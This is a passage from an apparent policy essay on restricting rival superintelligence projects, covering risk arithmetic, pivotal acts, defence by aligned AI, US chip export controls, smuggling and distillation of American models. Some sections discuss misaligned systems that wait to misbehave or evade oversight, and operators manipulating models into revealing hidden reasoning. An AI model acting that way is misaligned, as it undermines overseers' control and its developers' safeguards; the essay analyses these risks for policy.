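The riskier one's own project is, the less blocking a rival reduces the total risk. If p is the risk from one's own project and q is the risk from the rival's, blocking the rival lowers the total by q(1 − p), if nothing else changes. With both risks at 20%, that is 16 percentage points. If one's own project has a 60% risk instead, blocking the rival lowers the total by only 8 points, from 68% to 60%. Other domestic projects also reduce the benefit. With three American projects and one Chinese project, each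 at 20%, stopping the Chinese one lowers the total from 59% to 49%.

Assuming that the projects' risks are independent strengthens the case for blocking. Developers use similar training methods, so they may share a flaw that none of them has noticed. In the extreme case, two projects that each have a 20% risk of failure would either both fail or both succeed. The total risk would then be 20%, and blocking the rival would not reduce it. The risks are probably only partly correlated, since two careless projects may share a flaw in their method while only one has a manager who ignores the warnings.

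The 20% figure also depends on treating the danger as a single event. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that catastrophe could come at several stages, including long after the first AGI. They list risks that could arise even if every system did what its users intended, such as people gradually handing so much power to AI that they could no longer take it back. This could happen even in a state that had blocked all its rivals.

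### Other ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues begin with an argument that AI will destroy humanity. Its two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy us. Destruction here includes extinction, near-extinction and the permanent loss of human autonomy. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must reject one of the premises, and Cappelen and colleagues identify four main ways to do so. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming powerful enough. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy us. Or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason.

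A ban is therefore one of four ways to survive, so it is not strictly necessary, but the other three might fail. Cappelen and colleagues treat the four as layers of protection and multiply the chances that each one fails, given that the layers before it have failed. They do this for several sets of estimates, and the last column below extends their calculation by setting the chance of a ban to zero.

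| Outlook | Scientific barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction | With no ban possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Trusts alignment most | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Trusts a ban most | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

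The strong optimist can do without a ban. The person who trusts a ban most would lose about 20 percentage points of safety without one, while the pessimist, who has little faith in a ban either, would lose only about 7. Whether a ban is necessary in practice therefore depends on how much one trusts engineers to solve the problem and how likely a ban is to work. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable and put the overall danger at 5% or more. All these figures rest on guesses, and multiplying four guesses magnifies any error they share.

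The ban they have in mind would bind the whole world, including the country that proposed it, and would have to last for thousands of years, which makes it very different from an American embargo on China. They see three obstacles: people do not agree that AI threatens their existence, governments and companies want the benefits, and each developer bears only a small share of the risk it creates. A party that stops alone therefore gives up the rewards and still faces the danger from everyone else.

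Cappelen and colleagues think public debate, persuasion by AI systems themselves, or an accident might overcome these obstacles. The Hindenburg disaster ended the airship business, but air pollution kills about seven million people a year and has not led to a general ban on the devices that cause it. To lead to a ban, an AI accident would have to be large enough to frighten people, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to blame on some detail that engineers could fix. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that safety work that prevents medium-sized accidents may also prevent a ban.

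Cappelen and colleagues' main argument against relying on oversight is that small risks accumulate. A human supervisor can miss something, and an off switch can break. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disastrous failure in a thousand years would be about 63%. But this argument applies equally to a ban, which also depends on fallible people year after year. They concede that none of their examples of learning from accidents has restrained a technology for anything like a thousand years. A restriction that lasts a decade or two can only give people time to make another way of surviving work.

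### Defence by aligned AI

If careful developers built powerful AI first, or had much more of it, they might be able to contain a misaligned system that appeared elsewhere, and then nobody would need to stop every careless project. They could use their own AI to fix security holes, watch for intruders, develop vaccines and keep most of the world's money and industry under friendly control.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, set out the assumption that whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources, such as money and computing power, that are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose that careful developers and their AI systems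 hold 90% of these resources and a misaligned AI holds 10%. If the assumption is true, the misaligned AI should end up with about a tenth of the influence over the future. That would be a serious loss, but humans would still control most of the future.

Christiano offered this as an assumption for the sake of argument and as a goal for research, not as an established fact. It could fail in several ways. People who match a misaligned AI's influence might still not survive its attacks. If it released a deadly virus, for example, their ability to release one too would not protect them. People are also vulnerable to attacks on their food and air, which the AI does not need. Finally, the defenders may act more slowly because they obey laws and wait for committee decisions that don't constrain the attacker.

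Wei Dai, a researcher who questioned the idea in the comments on Christiano's post, saw a conflict between safety and competitiveness. He argued that a safe AI defers to its user, who makes mistakes, and that an unaligned AI can exploit those mistakes while deferring to no one. Some of the unaligned AI's strategies may also be too subtle for people to understand and therefore to copy. Christiano replied that the user could give a broad instruction, such as to make money and keep the user in control of the money, and let the AI work out how, rather than a narrow instruction such as to start a car company. But he worried that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

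Dai also argued that if the assumption were false, or too hard to make true, it would make more sense to seek a lead big enough to prevent unaligned AI from arising, or to get governments to prevent it together. So anyone who thinks defence will fail has a strong reason to support restrictions.

Defence and restriction can also work together. Christiano's assumption compares groups of similar size, so the defenders need far more resources than the attacker. Keeping a careless project small might be enough, even if nobody could shut it down. Export controls that left China with a tenth of America's computing power would fail as a ban but might still help the defenders, assuming the American systems were the aligned ones.

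If early misaligned systems are weak, defenders would also get some practice, but I would not rely on this much. Developers will remove the systems that misbehave early, and some of those that remain could be better at waiting to misbehave. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves. They also expect the balance between attack and defence to fluctuate as new abilities appear, and a single bad period could be enough to lose everything. I find defence plausible against a system somewhat stronger than its opponents' AI, but it seems unlikely to work against one that is far ahead.

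### Sharing safety methods with rivals

A state that fears an accident in a rival's laboratory could help the rival avoid it. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to prioritize its own safety work and joint work with other countries over racing. They cite as a precedent the American help with nuclear locks during the Cold War, mentioned earlier.

In the two-project example, if a shared method halved each project's risk from 20% to 10%, the total risk would fall from 36% to 19%. That is slightly better than the 20% that would remain if the state stopped the rival completely, and it requires no embargo or sabotage. Sharing would match blocking if it brought each project's risk down to about 10.6%. Sharing also makes the state's own project safer if the exchange goes both ways or if the effort produces methods that the state did not already have.

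Nobody has found a method that would keep a superintelligence aligned, so governments have none to share. Cappelen and colleagues find the existing techniques uninspiring. In training from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. This makes models easier to use, but it does not ensure that a model's goals will carry over to new situations.

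Sharing an alignment method also helps only if the rival uses it. A nuclear lock can be added to a finished weapon, but an alignment method may require changes throughout training. If the method makes the model slower or less capable, a rival in a hurry may leave it out. Sharing is therefore most promising for methods that require few changes to training and have little effect on the model's speed or capability, and for methods that a rival can test on its own models without trusting the country that sent them.

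Fear of domination is again an obstacle to sharing safety methods, because some of them also make a system more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a model better at following instructions, which helps it sell. A government unwilling to share these methods could still share test results, descriptions of failures and ways of detecting deception, which reveal less about how to build a stronger model.

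If every project used the same alignment method and it had a hidden flaw, they could all fail at once. That would not increase the chance of at least one failure, but it would leave no aligned system to defend against the misaligned ones. A state that relies on aligned AI for defence therefore has some reason to want projects to use different methods.

### Letting the first superintelligence set the limits

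Some people expect whoever builds the first aligned superintelligence to use it to stop everyone else's projects. On this view, restrictions are still necessary, but governments do not have to impose them in advance.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A group with a decisive lead in AI could form a singleton by keeping everyone else from catching up, and it could then end arms races permanently.

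Bostrom also saw that if a singleton turns bad, nobody is left to overtake it, take in its refugees or set a better example, as other states can when one state turns bad. He warned that creating a singleton by force would be risky while opponents still had significant power, as the United States and China both do today.

An act that stops the other projects is often called a pivotal act, meaning a single action that moves humanity off a dangerous path. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He argued that no weak AI could carry out such an act. A system able to stop every other project would be powerful enough to be dangerous, so its makers would have to align it first and could not rely on its weakness to keep them safe.

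The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to making such plans at all. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* he argued that they harm the institutions that adopt them. Team members may begin to suspect one another of planning to defect, and once the team has a powerful system, it will feel pressure to act quickly, before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) he added that other laboratories would fear what the team might do by mistake and would hurry to build a powerful system first. The team would also have to hire people willing to destroy other companies' property and violate national borders, and having such people on the staff might worry its own chief executive.

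In the two-project example, suppose that each project has a 20% risk of building a misaligned system, and that the first to finish, if its system is safe, is certain to stop the other. The total risk is then 20%, the same as if the rival had been blocked at the start. But if the plan frightens both projects into hurrying, and each one's risk rises to 40%, the total risk is also 40%. That is higher than the 36% they would have had without the plan, even though the pivotal act never fails.

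Critch preferred that many states and companies each make part of the change. His simplified example was a much more secure internet, with a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He said it would require monitoring every computer in the world and deciding what to do about countries that refused. Another commenter asked whether the network would fire into China or Russia if it detected a rogue AI there.

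I think Critch is right that a plan to overpower everyone can do harm long before anyone carries it out, especially if the plan becomes known. I also think Yudkowsky is right that spreading the work among many institutions does not remove the need for force against those who refuse. But a process that many governments have agreed to would give them less reason to hurry, and they could stop it partway if something went wrong.

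How fast AI improves also matters. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if AI improves fairly slowly, the first group to control an AGI will find it risky or bloody to stop the others. If it does not stop them, AGI will spread to many owners, and the first to attack will probably win. This argument assumes that the AGIs obey their owners, so alignment alone would not make the world safe from a malicious owner. It also assumes that attack beats defence, which Fearon's argument about nuclear retaliation gives reason to doubt, at least between states. If AI improves very quickly, the first group may be able to stop the others easily, but it will have had little time to check its own system before giving it that much power.

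## Withholding advanced chips

Sharing safety methods and defending with aligned AI may both fail, so a government might want a way to slow a rival's project from outside. The obvious first step is to withhold advanced chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, so there are four years of evidence about how such a restriction works.

### Why chips are the easiest input to block

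Very few companies can make a frontier AI chip. Nvidia designs most of them, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all the leading designs. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory beside the processor that supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of this memory. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

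A chipmaker without extreme ultraviolet machines has to use older ones, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres instead of 13.5. It can still print very small features by exposing the same layer of a chip several times, but each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error, so fewer chips on each wafer work. Chinese factories are in this position because the Dutch government has not let ASML sell them an extreme ultraviolet machine.

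All these companies are in the United States or in places friendly to it. Under the American foreign direct product rule, even a chip made abroad needs an American licence if it is made with certain American technology, so a Chinese company can't get round the controls simply by ordering from Taiwan.

Enforcement gets harder once chips leave the factory. Unlike uranium, they give off no radiation that a border guard could detect. Thousands of them fit in a warehouse, and a customer in Beijing can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet.

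### From the first controls to the H20

The Biden administration announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. They stopped Nvidia and its competitor AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as the think tank CSIS described in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both processing speed and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips.

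The speed limit was a score of 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

The ban covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could comply by staying under one of them. It sold China the A800 and H800, which had the same processing speed as its banned chips but slower links between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that the US government had put too much weight on link speed and had underestimated how far developers could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips.

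| Nvidia chip | TPP (approximate) | Interconnect, GB per second | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Blocked in October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Blocked in October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | Legal from late 2023, with an interruption in 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Possible with a licence since January 2026 |
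| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | Blocked |

A revision in October 2023 closed this gap. Access Partnership's *Access Alert* noted that it removed interconnect bandwidth as a test. The revision also added a test of speed relative to the chip's area, to stop companies from splitting one fast chip into several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but reads from memory faster than an H100, so it is poor for the first stage of training but good for running finished models. Running models has also become a larger part of making them, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of attempts.

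The 2023 revision also required a licence for chips going to Chinese companies' units abroad. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reminded exporters of this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needed a licence to import an H100 but could still rent one from someone else.

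In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. To reduce the risk of diversion, it also added 140 companies and organisations to its Entity List, a register of foreign buyers who need special licences, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the most ambitious version of the controls, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 chip in April 2025 and announced in May that it would not enforce the framework. By August it was allowing H20 sales again in return for a share of the revenue.

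### The H200

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, again in return for a share of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the licensing policy in January. Before that, officials presumed they would refuse a licence for such a chip. They now judge applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a separate limit. The H200 qualifies for this review, but the Blackwell chips do not.

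The Federal Register lists the conditions attached to the licences. Shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The seller must show that the exports will not use factory capacity that American customers need. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited users from renting the chips remotely.

The H200 has the same processing speed as the H800, which the United States banned in 2023, but has faster links and more memory. It is better than any chip China could buy before the controls began. A hundred thousand H200s could complete the illustrative training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP described earlier in about ten days. American policy has in effect kept China a certain distance behind the newest chip, and the permitted level has risen as Nvidia's products have improved. Such a limit can preserve a lead, but it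 cannot keep a project below any fixed level of capability, because the chips allowed in a few years will be better than those banned today.

### The November 2026 rule

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they could not legally buy. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives has twice passed bills to change this. The first stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

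The administration changed the policy itself in November 2026. The most detailed account is *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The new rule has two main parts.

The first applies to data centres outside the United States. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, which would take almost four years to complete the illustrative training run. The limit covers a single data centre or a group networked to share work as a unified whole.

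The second part requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, whoever the final user is. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is dated 15 November. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News dated 16 November, said that the rule took effect immediately, but BIS had only filed the text for public inspection that day.

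Qualifying shipments that were already on their way have a later deadline of 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat gives Washington leverage over, for example, a Malaysian company that already owns the chips, because Washington cannot easily take them back but can block sales of the next generation to that company.

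The rule has several gaps. It exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, but the same chips can train a language model, so inspectors would have to check what a customer is running. A company could also rent slightly less than the limit at each of a dozen unconnected sites. That would make it hard to train one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but the company could still serve users, because each copy of a finished model can run separately. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train their models at home and run them abroad. The rule applies only if the supplier knows about the Chinese customer, so that customer has a reason to hide its identity by renting through another company. The largest gap is that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States.

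The rule's modest stated aim is to "undermine the ability" of these companies to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

### Smuggling

Some smuggling is proven. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said workers in an American warehouse had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. The same day, Trump said he would permit sales of the H200.

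A much larger case is still in court. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server manufacturer. One of them, a former contractor, pleaded guilty in October. On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, 2026). The indictment alleges a conspiracy to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and Shao and the remaining defendant are fugitives. Super Micro faces no charges and blames "three rogue individuals".

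A chip plausibly costs $40,000 to $60,000, including its share of the server, so $2.5 billion would buy roughly 40,000 to 60,000 chips. The illustrative training run needed 10,000 chips for 104 days. If the allegation is true, one smuggling network obtained enough hardware for several such runs, though a single developer could have carried them out only if the chips ended up in the same place.

The indictment also alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, helped with the diversion, but prosecutors have not charged the company. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. According to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), Megaspeed says inspectors from the United States, Malaysia and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers.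 Nvidia also said that investigators had "debunked" the claims in 2025.

Newer reports make that defence harder to accept. *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. If so, banned chips reached China, but the story does not establish who sent them or whether Megaspeed knew. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of channelling chips worth at least $7.5 billion. That suspected total is three times the sum in the indictment.

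Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China are rough because smugglers hide their sales. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis now says restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 750,000 to a million chips.

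The new licences for Southeast Asia should make this trade harder. Konstantin Pilz, founder of the research group Center for Technology and Statecraft, told Rogelberg that the networks will probably have to move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. Senators have proposed requiring the Commerce Department to track chips after sale. A server at a known location could do this by sending the chip a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. This method would catch a chip that had moved from Malaysia to Shanghai if the owner kept it connected or regulators noticed that it had stopped replying.

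Export controls also depend on a government's willingness to enforce them. A government that also uses chips to bargain will sometimes choose not to close a gap it knows about. In November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the Commerce Department of acting late on Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News.

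### Remote rental

Rogelberg describes a report by Pilz's group that estimates that about 13% of China's remote access to American chips comes from data centres in the United States. ByteDance accounts for most of that share. The report expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud providers by the end of 2026, with a plausible range of 10,000 to 200,000. If ByteDance's chips made up the whole American share, China's remote access would total about 460,000 Blackwell chips (60,000 ÷ 0.13), though the true total could be several times higher or lower.

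Sixty thousand Blackwell chips, running as efficiently as the chips in the earlier example, could finish the illustrative training run in about eight days. Some of ByteDance's rentals may be unrelated to frontier models, since it still owns a fifth of TikTok's American business.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. For a single training run he is mostly right, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer who rents chips, while a company that owns them doesn't face that risk. Rogelberg notes the Carnegie Endowment's suggestion that Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily on its own soil. A government worried about a secret bid for superintelligence might therefore prefer Chinese developers to rent in Virginia, where it could watch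 the work and stop it, than to run smuggled chips in Shanghai. That is an argument for licensing and monitoring American rentals, which the rule currently leaves out altogether.

The November rule has already had some effect abroad. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Nobody can tell before the February deadline how much of this business will move elsewhere.

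### Stockpiles and Chinese-made chips

Each new control came after months of rumours, and Chinese companies used the time to stockpile. They ordered billions of dollars' worth of A800s and H800s before the 2023 revision. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, stocked up on memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. It also used an intermediary to obtain processor dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, from TSMC. In 2025, CSIS estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies, enough for about a million of its Ascend 910C chips, which use two each. A stockpile can supply a project for a few years, but it loses relative value as foreign chips improve.

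China's domestic chip production could last longer. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, much more advanced than the 14/16-nanometre threshold the controls had set. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made the processor without extreme ultraviolet machines. AI chips are harder to make because they are much larger than phone processors, so each one is more likely to have a flaw that ruins it, and because they also need high-bandwidth memory.

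Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, partly because some include chips assembled from the stockpiled TSMC dies and others include only what SMIC can make. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. A 910C has a little over a third of a B200's speed at 16-bit arithmetic. So even if Huawei met the target, a year's output would have slightly less than half the processing speed of 460,000 rented Blackwell chips.

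Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of AI computing power was about 5% of Nvidia's that year. He expected the figure to fall to 2% by 2027 because Nvidia would improve faster, even though Huawei would be making more and better chips.

Pilz and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 China had about 15% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and the United States had about 75%. They thought their list covered only 10% to 20% of what existed. They also counted each machine by its location, so a data centre in Malaysia counted as Malaysian even if all its customers were Chinese. Chinese companies can probably use a larger share of the world's compute than the share located in China.

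### China's few H200 orders

Chinese developers have not bought as many H200s as Washington will license, though one might expect them to if they are short of chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers a November interview in which Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders". He thought the Chinese were trying to build their own chips and were "probably many years behind".

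On this reading, Beijing is giving up computing power now so that Chinese chipmakers will have customers and China will be harder to blockade later. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would hardly make that choice, so the low orders would support Rendall and colleagues' view that China is not racing.

But the companies may also have access to better chips. A developer that can rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia, or buy smuggled ones, has less reason to apply for the slower H200, whose sale comes with customer checks and American paperwork. In that case, the low orders would be a result of gaps in the controls and would not be evidence of China's ambitions. Both explanations may be partly true, since the government and the companies have different interests. If overseas rental shrinks under the November rule and H200 orders then rise, the companies were relying on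 other routes. If orders stay low while developers run short of chips, Beijing's preference for Chinese chips is the more likely explanation.

### Delay or prevention

A simple calculation helps to show what a chip shortage can achieve. Call a project's computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms, its effective compute. Suppose that this grows by a factor of g each year and that the controls leave the project with 1/k of the chips it would otherwise have. It then reaches any given level of effective compute later by

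delay = log k / log g years

| Share of chips left | Effective compute triples each year | Effective compute grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 8 months | 4 months |
| One fifth | 18 months | 8 months |
| One tenth | 25 months | 12 months |

The growth rates are illustrative. Even losing nine tenths of its chips delays the project by only a year or two, because its remaining chips and its methods keep improving. The delay is shorter when progress is fast, which is when a government would most want more time.

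The formula assumes that the controls cut the rival's chips by a constant proportion. If McGuire is right that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia, and if the United States also closed the smuggling and rental routes, k would increase every year and so would the delay. The effect could be larger once AI systems do most AI research. Chips would then determine how many of these systems a country could run, so a country with a tenth of the chips would also improve its algorithms more slowly. This is the best argument for using chip controls to restrict superintelligence in particular, but it depends on the United States enforcing them much better than it has so far.

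Chip controls still fall short of prevention. They would have to keep a project's compute permanently below the level superintelligence requires. Nobody knows what that level is, and better algorithms keep lowering it. China can also make some advanced chips itself, and each tightening of the controls gives it more reason to make more. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in response to the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

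The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by several months to two years, though nobody can observe what they would have built with unlimited chips. Strict enforcement could lengthen the delay. A determined state with its own chip industry would still build superintelligence eventually, and sooner if it could copy other countries' models.

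## Catching up by copying models and improving algorithms

A project short of chips can copy the models of better-equipped projects or get more out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far these methods could help Chinese developers catch up. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A technique narrows such a gap only if it helps the smaller company more than the larger one, because the ratio stays the same if both become twice as efficient.

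### Distillation

A developer who wants to distil a strong model sends it many questions and tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to predict them token by token. The strong model can also score the weaker model's work for reinforcement learning, or write new tasks for it to practise on. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and the dispute is about rivals who do it without permission.

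The method needs little data. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason step by step, compared with 15 trillion for the illustrative training run described earlier. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on competition mathematics problems, against 79.8% for R1 itself. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9%, so a copy can be too small to reproduce the original's abilities.

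A distilled model mostly improves at the kinds of task covered by the questions used to train it. It often does worse on obscure facts, and a developer that wants reliable reasoning in many settings still has to run its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company come close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

Copying a model is also likely to leave out its safeguards. A company that wants a model that is better at programming has no reason to collect examples of the original model refusing to help with a bioweapon. A rival could therefore gain much of a model's ability but little of the benefit of the work done to make it safe, which is the opposite of what anyone worried about misalignment would want.

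### What American companies reported in 2026

In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

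The next campaign was larger. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Anthropic told American lawmakers in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day.

Some campaigns targeted the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This text is valuable training material because it shows how to reach an answer, and OpenAI hides it from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from early July, manipulated the company's models into reproducing the hidden text without needing to break any encryption or enter a database. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

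American security agencies made the broadest accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as "the core" of their strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They advise American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers their models give suspected distillers, to make those answers less useful as training data.

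The advisory is weaker on how much the copying mattered. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and both American models came out after the middle of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of the Chinese models, but the mid-2025 date would still be wrong.

They also state that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives this some support, as it mentions one distillation case that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, Anthropic's most capable. But Moonshot had little time to use the data. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Fable 5 came out around 9 June, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July. Five weeks is long enough to improve the last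 stage of training, but hardly long enough to affect the first, which takes months for a model of that size.

Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own architecture. She Zongming (2026) repeats this defence in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, and adds that Moonshot released a better model, K3.1 Pro, in October, after the American companies had tightened their protections. But Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on answers it had collected from American models earlier, so the release is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also attributes K3 to competent scaling of known methods. Chinese developers have very probably distilled American models on a large scale and benefited from it, but the claim that they could not have built good models without it is much harder to support.

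Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a company needs chips to train on the outputs it extracts from another company's model. That is true, though Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

### Theft of weights and research secrets

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model itself rather than an imitation. Training the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example took 10,000 chips more than three months, but at two bytes per weight, the finished model is an 800-gigabyte file that fits on a pocket-sized drive.

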